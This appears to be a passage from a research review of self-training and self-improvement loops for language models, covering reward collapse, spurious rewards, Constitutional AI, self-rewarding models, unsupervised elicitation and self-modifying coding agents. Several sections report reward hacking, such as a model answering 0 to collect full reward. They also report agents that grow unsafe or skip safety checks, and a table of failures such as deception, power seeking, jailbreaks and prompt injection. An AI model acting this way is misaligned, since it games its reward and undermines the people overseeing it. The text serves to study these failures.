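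A collapsed model may still be able to do the calculations. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of training on majority votes. On a question about preparing a sugar solution, the model correctly calculated the amount needed, 68.4 grams. On another about the maximum speed of a wheel, it derived the right formula. It then gave 0 as its final answer to both and received the full reward.

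The problem has appeared in several models. Shafayat and colleagues saw a similar collapse in Qwen3-14B-Base on DAPO, and *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports sharp declines in three other Qwen models trained on MATH.

Shafayat and colleagues think the models in the TTRL experiments improved without collapsing because their training sets were small. When all of a model's answers to a question earn the same reward, the model has nothing more to learn from that question. A model trained on only 30 questions soon answers each of them the same way every time and stops changing, whereas one trained on thousands of new questions can always increase its reward by making its answers more consistent.

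They had some success at preventing the collapse. One method was to keep the original model's votes fixed as pseudo-labels throughout training. This reached about the same accuracy and was stable, because a model can't change a fixed list of answers by agreeing with itself. The frozen scorer in the Intuitor experiment was easier to exploit because its scores depended on everything the model wrote, including text unrelated to the question.

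Training only on the third of DAPO where the original model's answers agreed most also avoided a collapse for three passes through the data. But the average reward quickly reached about 0.9, which left little for the model to learn. A more direct method is to stop training when accuracy peaks. Shafayat and colleagues found that labelling 1 percent of DAPO, about 174 problems, was enough to find the peak. Those labels are an outside signal, even though they are used only to choose when to stop.

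### Gains from random rewards

A training loop can raise a model's accuracy even when its rewards contain no information about which answers are right. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues reported that the updates from random rewards don't always cancel out. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, random rewards raised the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Qwen2.5-Math models also gained from rewards for using the right format, and even from rewards for wrong answers.

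Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. The gains of the Qwen model also largely disappeared on AIME 2025.

Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is clipping, which limits how much a single update can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20 percent, a token with a probability of 2 percent can rise only to 2.4 percent, while one at 90 percent can rise to 100 percent. Random updates therefore don't fully cancel out, and they favour what the model already tends to do, which for Qwen2.5-Math includes reasoning in the style of computer code.

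Another explanation is that the model had seen the test problems before. Given the first 60 percent of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest 54.6 percent of the time, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) hypothesises that such training switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. *Checking the Checkers* also cites a study in which only correct rewards gave stable gains on a benchmark the models couldn't have memorised.

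*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) used training problems absent from Qwen2.5-Math's listed training sources and found that random rewards mainly change how varied a model's outputs are. Using such training problems doesn't rule out memorization as an explanation, however, because the model could still have memorized the test problems.

A more recent experiment suggests that this effect is not peculiar to Qwen. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), random rewards raised the accuracy of one version of OLMo-2 from 20.5 percent to as much as 68.5 percent in 500 steps. The training prompts told the model to solve a mathematics problem, but the "problem" was a string of random tokens. The results were very different without that instruction. Because neither the rewards nor the questions contained any mathematics, the model must already have had the ability. The same pattern appeared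 in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

Random rewards can also raise a model's accuracy, so higher accuracy is weak evidence that a loop corrected itself. To show that votes or confidence scores caused the gain, researchers need to run the same training with random rewards and compare. In the TTRL experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 36.7 points on MATH-500 when trained on votes, but random rewards have given the same model 21.4 points, so the votes shouldn't get credit for the whole gain. The two experiments used different settings, so subtracting one number from the other wouldn't show how much the votes contributed.

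The model's own rewards probably do contribute something. Shafayat and colleagues' model improved about as much with votes as with an answer key on AIME 2025, an exam that took place after the release of Qwen2.5-Math. In Zhao and colleagues' setup, random rewards led to collapse, while self-certainty gave stable gains. But in all these cases the rewards could be working by bringing out a standard already latent in the model, since even a reward with no information about the correct answer can sometimes do that.

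### Training with a perfect checker

If self-training only makes existing ability more reliable, the original model should match the trained model if given enough attempts. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (Strozzi, 2026) tested this with Qwen3-4B and a small programming language for editing text. The model saw two examples of an edit, such as turning a full name into initials, and had to write a program that would make the same edit to other text.

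Such tasks are easy to create, because a computer can generate a random program and run it on some names or dates. The model must then work out the program from these examples, which is much harder. An interpreter, the software that runs the programs, gives an exact outside signal by testing the model's attempt on examples the model hasn't seen. No person or stronger model contributes solutions, so Strozzi could attribute any new ability to the loop.

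In each round, the model attempted new tasks, the interpreter identified the programs that worked, and the next model trained on those programs. The table shows pass@8 and pass@64, in percent, before and after two rounds.

| | Easier tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 8 attempts, before | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 8 attempts, after | 53.0 | 46.0 |
| 64 attempts, before | 68.0 | 57.5 |
| 64 attempts, after | 61.5 | 52.5 |

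The trained model does better than the original model when each gets eight attempts, but worse when each gets 64. Strozzi found this reversal in all four training runs, on both sets of tasks. On the easier tasks, going from eight attempts to 64 added 22 points to the original model's score and 8.5 to the trained model's. Training had made some solutions much more common at the expense of rarer ones. The original model was Qwen3-4B after training on examples of the programming language, not the released version.

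The gains also shrank from the first round to the second, whereas they should have grown if each improvement had helped produce the next. On the easier tasks, the eight-attempt score, averaged over the four runs, rose by 7.2 points in the first round and 1.9 in the second. On the harder tasks, it rose by 5.1 points and then 2.8.

The trained model covered fewer tasks, which would have been easy to miss because the training data looked more varied. The number of different working programs collected for each solved task rose from 2.79 to 4.05.

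Strozzi used the interpreter's verdicts to train a second copy of the model to choose among candidate programs that fit both visible examples. This raised the share of tasks with a correct final choice by an average of 9.1 percentage points, all of it from tasks on which the candidates disagreed. On about 11 percent of tasks, the original model's 64 attempts included programs that fit the visible examples but no correct program, so no method of choosing among them could have solved those tasks.

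This is a small experiment with one model, one artificial language and two rounds of training, and the loop has no way to encourage unusual attempts. Strozzi contrasts it with ProRL, a 2025 project that used much longer reinforcement learning and reported solving problems that the original model never solved in any number of attempts tested. Strozzi's results don't refute that claim, but they give a reason to be cautious about it. Some types of task seemed impossible for the model when the test included only three to five tasks of each type, but the model solved 5 to 38 percent of such tasks in a larger sample.

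### Apparent progress in a model that never trained

Sampling error can make an unchanged model seem to acquire new abilities. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured this by giving a frozen copy of Qwen3-8B the same tests as their trained models.

The researchers first used the common method of having the model answer each problem once, always choosing its most likely next token. When they tested the same frozen model twice on 200 MATH-500 problems, it seemed to have learned six problems and forgotten nine. This method should give the same answer every time, but processing many requests together introduces small numerical differences that can change the answer. Sending the requests one at a time removed most of the changes.

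Another common measure counts the problems a model solves after training that the original never solved. The frozen model failed 25 of 60 AIME problems on all 128 attempts, then solved seven of those 25 in a second test of 128 attempts. A model with a 1 in 200 chance of solving a problem on each attempt will miss it in all 128 attempts about 53 percent of the time. If it does, it still has a 47 percent chance of solving the problem at least once in the next 128. Requiring two successes instead of one reduced the number of these false discoveries but didn't eliminate them.

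Xu and colleagues therefore pooled 11 tests of the untrained model, which gave 1,408 attempts per problem, and used a statistical test to look for real changes. They found no changes when they applied this statistical test to the untrained model.

They then compared three kinds of training, each lasting three rounds, with 256 new problems per round from a set that didn't overlap with the exams. In the first two, Qwen3-8B trained on its own solutions, filtered by majority vote in one and by an answer key in the other. In the third, it trained on solutions from gpt-oss-120b, a larger OpenAI model, also filtered by the answer key. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2025 and 2026 and, in the last column, the number of improvements on the 22 problems that the untrained model had solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts.

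| Solutions and filter | Accuracy before → after | Rarely solved problems improved |
|---|---|---|
| Own, majority vote (three runs) | 18.0 → 21.3; 17.8 → 16.3; 17.9 → 18.6 | 0 to 2 |
| Own, answer key (one run) | 17.7 → 19.5 | 2 |
| Larger model's, answer key (three runs) | 18.0 → 31.0; 17.7 → 32.4; 17.7 → 33.5 | 8 to 11 |

The answer key made little difference here when Qwen3-8B trained on its own solutions, but training on the larger model's solutions helped. An answer key can only reject bad solutions, so it can't help with a problem if the model never writes a good one. The larger model supplied methods that Qwen3-8B rarely found on its own.

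This may not be a new ability, though. On the ten problems that the untrained model had never solved in 1,408 attempts, training on the larger model's solutions led to improvement on five, and training on Qwen3-8B's own solutions led to improvement on two with either filter. That difference is too small to rule out chance. The training was also fairly short, at about 270 steps, and adjusted only a small set of added weights.

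Self-training also made the models worse at some problems, which average accuracy doesn't show. Xu and colleagues tested the models on 1,163 problems chosen because Qwen3-8B solved them only some of the time. Training with the answer key raised accuracy on these problems by 5.6 points, but 106 of them went from usually solved to usually unsolved. After training with majority voting, 88 did. The frozen model, which received no training, typically showed about eight such changes.

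### What an outside check adds

The experiments suggest that an outside check matters more the longer a loop runs. In short runs, training on votes often works nearly as well as training on an answer key. On DAPO, the two models performed similarly at first, but then the one trained on the answer key kept improving while the one trained on votes collapsed.

Checking answers against a key may also make the results more dependable. On a smaller set of 175 problems, Xu and colleagues ran each method three times. Training with the answer key raised accuracy by between 5.6 and 6.9 points every time, while majority voting raised it by 4.0 points in the first run and lowered it by 2.8 and 1.0 points in the next two. They consider three runs too few for a firm comparison between the methods, which seems right, but the first voting run alone would have been misleading.

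Checking a closed loop's pseudo-labels against an answer key can also fail to reveal that the model is getting worse. Xu and colleagues tried a version of majority voting that used reinforcement learning, closer to the original TTRL method. In all three runs on the AIME comparison, the model ended up repeating itself until it reached the length limit. Between two rounds of one run, the majority votes on the training problems went from 77.9 to 85.1 percent correct, and the answers agreed with each other more. Between the same two rounds, the share of test answers that reached the length limit rose from 47 to 96 percent.

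A loop can benefit from outside information even without a complete answer key. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a tool-based check to the voting in TTRL so that a less common right answer can beat a popular wrong one. This helps where voting is weakest, but only if a tool can check the answer.

### Fields without an answer key

Mathematics and programming suit these loops unusually well. Pretraining data contain a lot of correct mathematics, so a model's most common answer has a fair chance of being right. The answers are also short enough to compare. A computer can easily count how many times a model answered 204, but two essays on the causes of a war will almost never be identical. Before essays can be put to a vote, a person or program has to judge which ones give the same answer, and that judgement can be wrong.

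The training loops were also not fully closed, because the researchers used answer keys to find out which settings worked and which version of the model to keep, although the models never saw the answers. Zuo and colleagues found that their method could fail if they chose an unsuitable sampling temperature (which controls how varied the answers are) or number of questions per update. Shafayat and colleagues knew that their model had peaked at around step 500 because they could score it against the correct answers. In a field with no answer key, researchers would need another way to make these choices.

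Failures would also be harder to notice on moral or historical questions. A model that answers 1 to every mathematics question has obviously stopped doing mathematics. But if a model trained on moral or historical questions settled on one mistaken view and argued for it fluently, its answers would agree with each other and earn a high reward, just as they would if the view were correct.

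## Experiments that train models on their own judgements of values and quality

Developers have no answer key for judging whether a chatbot's reply is harmless, helpful or well written. They usually pay people to compare pairs of replies, then train a *preference model* to predict which reply people would choose. The preference model's scores serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. Several groups have had a language model make the comparisons instead. This is cheaper, but the standard for a good reply then has to come from a source other than people's comparisons.

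### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic replaced human judgements about harm with the judgements of a model guided by 16 written principles. They started with a model trained on human feedback to be helpful, which would also help with harmful requests.

In the first stage, the model answered 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful replies, then criticised each answer using a randomly chosen principle and rewrote it. People had written just under a quarter of the prompts, and a model had written the rest. When a user asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, for example, the model recommended an app. It then criticised this answer as an invasion of privacy and rewrote it to advise the user against doing so. After four rounds of critique and revision, the researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions, mixed with helpful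 answers to ordinary prompts.

Next, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate language model read both answers and a principle, then estimated how likely each answer was to be the one that followed the principle better. These probabilities, such as 70 percent for answer A, became the labels. A preference model was trained on these labels and on 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then trained the assistant to write answers that the preference model scored higher.

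Paid raters judged the resulting model less harmful than an equally helpful model trained on human labels for harm. It rarely gave evasive answers to sensitive questions and usually explained its objections instead.

This wasn't a closed loop, because people supplied the principles, the helpfulness labels, examples of good critiques and many of the prompts. The model that labelled the answers also stayed fixed, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a model's judgements of harm changed with each round of training.

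### What the principles leave to the model

One of the principles is to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". This is useful only to a model that already has a fair idea of what such a person would say. The principle specifies which of the model's existing standards to apply, and the model must have learned that standard in pretraining.

Two of Bai and colleagues' results support this reading. Using more principles did not significantly change how harmless the revised answers were, although the researchers thought it made them more varied. But when the researchers wrote and ranked 438 pairs of replies, larger models were better judges, agreeing with their rankings more often.

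The model's critiques were often wrong. In response to a question about shoplifting, one revision called stealing "unethical and illegal", but the next critique faulted it for not mentioning that theft was illegal. A later critique called the wording too intense for young children, though the conversation had not mentioned children. The revisions were still generally less harmful than the original answers, and large models did almost as well without the critiques.

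In mathematics, by contrast, bad feedback was the main reason that revisions failed. The difference makes sense because a wrong numerical answer, such as 308, has only one correct replacement. A harmful reply has many acceptable replacements, so a model can make it safer without working out exactly what was wrong with it.

Models trained too much became overly harsh, or told users "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to most of the hostile prompts. These replies earned high rewards, so people had to read them to notice the problem. The researchers then rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction. They also found that when the labelling model reasoned before choosing, training worked better if they capped the weight of any choice at 60 percent.

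Anthropic has continued to present the method as a way to reduce the work of reviewing outputs. Its *Claude's Constitution* describes principles that steer the model away from toxic or discriminatory replies and from helping with illegal or unethical activities. In a later study, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), most of them Anthropic researchers, suggest that a model could label which replies follow each principle without human labels, but that people would still have to check whether it interprets the principles as intended.

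### A model that grades its own answers

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) came closer to a closed loop by having the same model write answers and grade them. The researchers first fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 3,200 human-written examples and 1,630 grading examples. An earlier version of the model had written the grading examples, but the researchers kept only those that agreed with human rankings.

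In each self-rewarding round, the model wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each one out of five. The researchers averaged three scores per answer, then trained the model to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest-scoring one. The next round used the updated model as both writer and judge.

The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's, the average length of the answers, how often the model's scores ranked two answers in the same order as people did, and the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark.

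| Stage | Preferred by GPT-4 (%) | Average length | Agreement with people (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-rewarding | 9.9 | 1,092 | 78.7 | 60.3 |
| After one round | 15.4 | 1,552 | 80.4 | 59.3 |
| After two rounds | 20.4 | 2,552 | 81.7 | 57.7 |

The gains also appeared when GPT-4 compared successive versions directly. It preferred the model after one round to the starting model on 55.5 percent of prompts and the starting model on 11.7 percent, with the rest tied. It preferred the model after two rounds to the model after one on 47.7 percent of prompts and the earlier model on 12.5 percent.

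But the answers had more than doubled in length, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers tend to get higher ratings. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, which protects against a preference for the first answer but not for the longer one. The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts, without knowing which model had written them, and agreed that the later versions were better. This is useful support, although length can sway people too.

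Most of the improvement in the model's grading came from the examples checked against human rankings. Before training on them, the model agreed with people on 65.1 percent of pairs. The examples raised this by 13.6 points, and two rounds of self-rewarding added only 3 more. Agreement also depended heavily on the wording of the grading instructions. With a different five-point scale, it was only 26.6 percent before the model saw the examples.

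Meanwhile, the model got slightly worse at some tasks with known answers. It lost 2.6 points on GSM8K, 4.4 on a set of science questions and 3.6 on a set of factual ones. The training prompts weren't aimed at these skills, so the model's answers to everyday requests may still have improved. But a rising preference score doesn't mean that a model is improving in general.

The researchers also used a second outside model, Claude 2, to compare versions saved during training and decide when to stop.

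### Judging the judge

If a model gets better at writing answers but not at judging them, it may learn to exploit its own grading. A later method, Meta-Rewarding, tries to prevent this. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how one model writes answers as the actor, scores them as the judge, and rates the quality of those judgements as the meta-judge. Training then improves both its answers and its judging.

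A meta-judge could catch careless grading, such as a score that doesn't match the reasons given for it. But the same model plays all three roles, so they may share a mistaken preference. If the model is biased toward long answers, it can write them, score them highly as judge and approve those scores as meta-judge. A fourth role would have the same problem, a version of the regress that Demski wants his learner to escape.

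Self-rewarding has also worked less well where answers are easier to check. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that existing methods perform poorly in mathematics and has the model judge individual steps instead of whole answers. Tayal and colleagues consider circularity the main challenge for self-critique in general, because a model giving itself feedback can't identify information it lacks.

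### Labels that fit together

Wen and colleagues' method, *internal coherence maximisation*, doesn't ask a model to grade anything. It searches for a set of labels that fit together, using a score closely related to the coherence that Qiu and colleagues analyse:

score = α × Σ log P(label | all the other labels) − number of contradictions

The sum is higher when the model can easily predict each label from the others, and α sets how much this matters relative to contradictions. For example, suppose a model has to label the claims "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests". Labeling both true fits a single idea of harmlessness, so each label makes the other easier to predict.

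The search typically starts with eight random labels. It then repeats three steps:

1. Pick a claim and give it the label that the model finds most probable, given all the current labels.
2. Change labels where necessary to remove contradictions.
3. Keep the result if the score has risen. If it has fallen, keep the result only occasionally.

The last step stops the search from getting stuck with a poor set of labels. With the researchers' settings, the search initially has about a 61 percent chance of keeping a change that lowers the score by 5, but this chance falls to about 2 percent after 1,000 steps.

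People still write the rules about contradictions, but these can be very simple. For comparisons, the only rule was that A can't be better than B while B is better than A. Without this rule, the search almost always gave every comparison the same label.

The researchers fine-tuned pretrained Llama models on the resulting labels. The table compares these models' accuracy, in percent, with that of models trained on reference labels and on labels from GPT-4o. The reference labels were the correct answers in every task except Alpaca, a set of paired chatbot replies, where individual people supplied the labels.

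| Task | Reference labels | GPT-4o's labels | The model's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking school mathematics | 78.1 | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 92.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 |
| Guessing which blogger is male | 80.5 | 77.0 | 79.7 |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 |

The models did almost as well when trained on their own labels as when trained on correct ones, although their accuracy before training was often close to chance. People guessed the bloggers' gender correctly only about 60 percent of the time, so the models' labels were much more accurate than human ones on this task.

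In the Alpaca experiment, Wen and colleagues tested the models against the majority view of four people, while each human training label came from one person. The result therefore shows that the model trained on its own labels was better at predicting what most people would say, but this doesn't mean its standard of helpfulness was better than theirs. The model may simply have averaged out individual people's mistakes and tastes.

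Other tests suggest the standard was already in the model. Even when all the starting labels were wrong, accuracy fell only moderately. The model also learned more from its own labels than from labels with the same number of random errors, probably because its own mistakes fitted its existing understanding of the task.

### Training a chatbot this way

Wen and colleagues also used a scaled-up version of the method to train a chatbot based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The pretrained model labelled which reply in each of 5,000 pairs was more "helpful, harmless, and honest", and a preference model trained on these labels supplied the reward. They trained a second chatbot with human labels of the same quality as those Anthropic uses for its products.

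On average, the two chatbots scored about the same. The one trained without human labels did better on conversation and safety and worse on mathematics and programming. But the scores came from a preference model based on Claude 4 Opus, which is made by the same company as Sonnet. If Opus and Sonnet tend to rate the same replies highly, the preference model may have favoured the chatbot trained without human labels.

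The Sonnet preference model trained on human labels was more accurate on average than the other Sonnet preference model in a more direct comparison, which used a benchmark of replies with known preferences. It reached 66 percent on two difficult parts of the benchmark, where most preference models did little better than guessing. Good human labels can apparently teach a model distinctions that it wouldn't make on its own.

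### A taste for poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues designed one task to make their method fail. They imagined someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and produced pairs of poems in which only one mentioned it. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model labelled which poem in each pair was better without any information about this preference, and did no better than guessing.

The model could surely have recognised the word "sun". Labels that favoured every sun poem would also have been coherent, because a few of them would be enough to predict the rest. But nothing led the model to connect the word with quality. The search can find a standard only if the model represents both the relevant feature and its relevance to the question.

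This experiment comes close to testing the strong form of the question. The standard was definite, people could measure progress towards it, and nothing in the model or the loop favoured it. The loop made no progress. This result agrees with the proof that many consistent sets of labels can satisfy the same test, and with the argument that a learner needs some basis for choosing which way to resolve a conflict.

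This is only one test, though, and the preference was arbitrary, so nothing else the model knew could have helped it. Someone who reflects on fairness, by contrast, may find clues in many related beliefs. A closed loop could reach better values than those in its training data only if the model's existing beliefs contain such clues to them. The loop would then be bringing out a latent standard, because the model would already hold some of the relevant information.

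### When the wrong feature stands out

A model can also represent the right standard and follow a different one. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested this by having Llama 3.1 8B assess whether claims from PolitiFact, a fact-checking website, were accurate. With almost every method they tried, the labels matched the claims' political leaning better than their accuracy. When the task was to identify sexually explicit comments, the labels from most methods matched toxicity at least as well as sexual explicitness.

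They used prompts and probes instead of fine-tuning, so their results don't test Wen and colleagues' full method. But one of the prompting methods repeatedly relabels examples using the model's previous labels, and in earlier work this method's labels were about as accurate as those from internal coherence maximisation.

In another test, Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to mathematics problems with liberal and conservative claims about what is right. They wanted methods to give confident scores to the solutions and middling scores to the political claims, so that nearly all the variation in scores would come from the mathematics. For every method that used no labels on these tasks, the mathematics contributed less than 60 percent of the variation, where 50 percent would mean equal contributions. These methods were therefore roughly as confident about the political claims as about the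 mathematics.

The researchers acknowledge that mixing arithmetic with politics is artificial. But a loop that trained on such labels could turn a model's slight political leaning into a firm opinion without any new reason for it.

A little outside information sometimes helped a lot. When at least 99 percent of the training examples were safe, no fully unsupervised method ranked safe computer commands above malicious ones more than 75 percent of the time. A probe trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger did so 87 percent of the time with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but only 67 percent with the 8-billion-parameter model, so the approach isn't dependable yet.

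### Values that the reward leaves out

A training loop can weaken a value just by rewarding something else. Yuan and colleagues' grading instructions gave points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, but not for avoiding harm. Under those rules, a clear guide to committing a crime could score higher than a refusal. They didn't measure whether their model became less safe, and they list safety tests as future work. They also suggest that a model told to judge safety might get better at it over successive rounds. That is possible, but their experiment didn't test it.

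Bai and colleagues saw this kind of erosion in a model trained only on human feedback about helpfulness. Its harmfulness score rose during training, probably because it became more willing to help with dangerous requests. The critiques and revisions had the opposite effect, with each round making answers less harmful but also less helpful. Neither result came from a closed loop, but a model that grades its own helpfulness would face the same trade-off.

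A model's behaviour can also get worse without any change to its weights. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied agents, AI systems that carry out tasks using tools. Some agents became less safe after accumulating memories of earlier tasks, and some introduced security flaws into tools they made and reused. Even agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models at the time, had these problems. Tayal and colleagues describe a similar risk, in which a poor lesson stored in memory causes mistakes in later tasks.

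These agents learned from experience of their environment, so they had an outside signal, but it evidently didn't protect them. An outside signal can correct a model only about the things it measures. For example, if an agent finishes a task faster by skipping a safety check, the success is real, and a memory of it may encourage the agent to skip the check again.

### Conflicts between norms

Chatbot developers often want a model to be helpful, honest and harmless, but these norms can conflict in a single request. In *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, Millière (2025) argues that current training doesn't teach models to handle such conflicts. Preference training rewards acceptable replies to particular kinds of prompt, and he thinks this produces shallow habits instead of an ability to weigh one norm against another.

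Millière's main evidence is that people can still manipulate models into breaking their norms, often by making one norm seem to require breaking another. Humans fall for manipulation too, but he draws on moral psychology to argue that they're generally more resilient, because they can stop and consider which norm matters more in the circumstances. He thinks models that write out their reasoning still have this problem and may have new weaknesses.

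If he's right, self-training on values has trouble with the first step in the argument from conflict, which is detecting that two commitments clash. A model that judges each reply by whichever norm seems most prominent may label replies consistently without ever detecting the clash.

Constitutional AI is a partial reply to Millière, who thinks models lack the ability to recognise new conflicts between values. Bai and colleagues set out to reduce the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, and their model learned to decline harmful requests and explain why, which is better than dodging them. This shows that training can improve how a model handles a familiar conflict, but it doesn't show that the model could recognise a new one.

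Manipulation is a demanding test, so a model that fails it may still notice conflicts between norms in ordinary conversations. Millière's evidence therefore better supports the claim that this ability isn't robust than the claim that it doesn't exist. Even a model that noticed every conflict would need some basis for deciding which norm should take priority.

### When people change the standard

In Bai and colleagues' work, people decided how to resolve the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. In their earlier project, the researchers had asked raters to choose the more harmless reply, and the raters often chose evasive ones. For the new comparisons, they told raters to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one if both were equally harmless.

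The new instructions changed the results. A model trained on the older human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness was rated less harmless later in training, probably because it was becoming more evasive. On a separate scale of absolute harmfulness, the same kind of model became steadily less harmful. Both measures came from human judgements, although the second used a model trained to predict them.

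Both measures have some merit. An evasive reply does little direct harm, but it can leave someone without help they need, and people disagree about how much that matters. The researchers therefore had to decide what the raters should value before they could tell whether training had worked.

People can at least read these replies and argue about them. Canavan and colleagues worry more about uses where people can't judge the answers, such as detecting when an AI system breaks the law in ways humans wouldn't notice. A method might do well on every available benchmark but fail at this task, and its users might not find out until the failure had done serious damage.

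## Self-improvement loops in use at AI developers

Researchers can run a closed loop just to see whether it collapses, but developers who want a loop to produce something useful need a standard they can trust. The standards they choose therefore show what they rely on.

### Who checks the work

The survey by Chen and colleagues covers 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, nearly three quarters of them posted in 2026. It sorts them by what the system improves:

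| What the system improves | Papers |
|---|---|
| Its behaviour in use, such as its revised answers or stored skills | 393 |
| Its weights, by training on data or rewards it generates | 340 |
| Its evaluator | 318 |
| AI research itself | 139 |
| None of these (theory, limits and safety) | 60 |

The survey's second axis is who validates the improvement. In the first arrangement, a person reviews every change. In the second, an automatic signal does the scoring, while people audit the results and decide what to release. Nearly all the papers fall into this group. In the third, which the survey calls closed, the system generates, checks and applies its own improvements without human review.

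The survey uses "closed" differently, to mean that no human reviews the loop. A chess program that trains on its own games with nobody watching is closed in this sense, even though the rules provide an outside signal, while a majority-voting loop isn't closed if a person decides whether to keep the result. So we can't tell from the survey's finding how many loops have an outside signal.

In the survey, almost every new system for revising answers bases its criticism on something external, such as code execution results or retrieved documents, and papers on unaided self-correction have become rare. Chen and colleagues call this a retreat from autonomy that improved reliability. They also cite a test of agents that use written procedures called skills. Skills written by people raised the agents' success rate by 16.2 percentage points, but those written by language models gave no measurable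 gain.

An outside signal doesn't guarantee success. In one study, a model trained on programming problems with an external automatic check, and its performance first improved and then collapsed, sometimes to near zero, within a single run.

### Programs that improve programs

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, improves programs instead of a model's weights. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how the system imitates natural selection. AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs, and a language model makes altered copies of the better ones. An evaluator scores the copies, and the best join the population. Chen and colleagues count AlphaEvolve as part of self-improvement because some of the algorithms it discovers feed back into the infrastructure for developing AI.

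AlphaEvolve uses a language model to vary a program, but people decide what counts as an improvement, because the user typically supplies the evaluator. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a programmer also provides the instructions and the first program.

That decision can be difficult to put into an evaluator. Suppose someone wants to place ten points in a square so that the closest two are as far apart as possible, and the evaluator measures only the smallest distance. A program could get an enormous score by spreading the points far beyond the square. The evaluator also needs to check that every point is inside the square, but whoever writes it might not think of that until this happens.

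This example is made up, but people who use AlphaEvolve face the same general difficulty. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months finding out which constraints and rewards best guided the system to valid solutions, so in effect they were correcting the standard while the system improved the programs.

The Darwin Gödel Machine goes further by rewriting its own code. It takes its name from the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that changes itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, used tests instead. They began with a simple coding agent, consisting of a language model and a program that lets it run commands and edit files. Each of the 80 rounds had three steps:

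1. The system picks an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. That agent studies the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code.
3. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks, and joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

The best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks taken from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real open-source software, while the first agent solved 20 percent. The language model inside the agent stayed the same throughout, but the best agent could view and edit files more precisely, and it made several attempts at a task before having a model choose the best attempt.

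When the original agent made all the modifications, progress soon tapered off. This suggests that the agents' improvements also made them better at improving themselves. In Strozzi's training loop, by contrast, the gains shrank with each round.

The agents' gains extended beyond the test used to develop them. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, a different programming benchmark, where the first agent scored 14.2 percent. But selection exaggerated some of the gains. When the researchers ran the system on Polyglot, the best agent solved 38 percent of the 50 tasks used to evaluate it during the run but only 30.7 percent of the full benchmark. The first agent scored about 14 percent on both.

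Here, too, people set the standard. The benchmarks already existed, and the system couldn't change the rules for maintaining the archive or choosing which agents to modify. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out properties such as safety, the loop could amplify bad behaviour over many generations.

Chen and colleagues describe a later system, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, that improves its evaluator along with its agents. A loop that did this without human review could change its own definition of "better". Such a loop would bear more directly on the strong form of the question, but Chen and colleagues found few studies of loops that run without review.

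### Automated alignment researchers

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. In an Anthropic project, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents do some of it. The researchers chose ten kinds of bad behaviour that were widely studied and that a released model might plausibly show:

| Failure | What the model does |
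|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request because of a manipulative prompt |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Acts harmfully or secretly to gain an unneeded advantage |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that a source doesn't support |
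| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group determine what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a substitute for the goal the user cares about |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, used it to train a small model for about half an hour, and sent the result to a separate evaluator. The agents could read one another's results but never saw the test questions.

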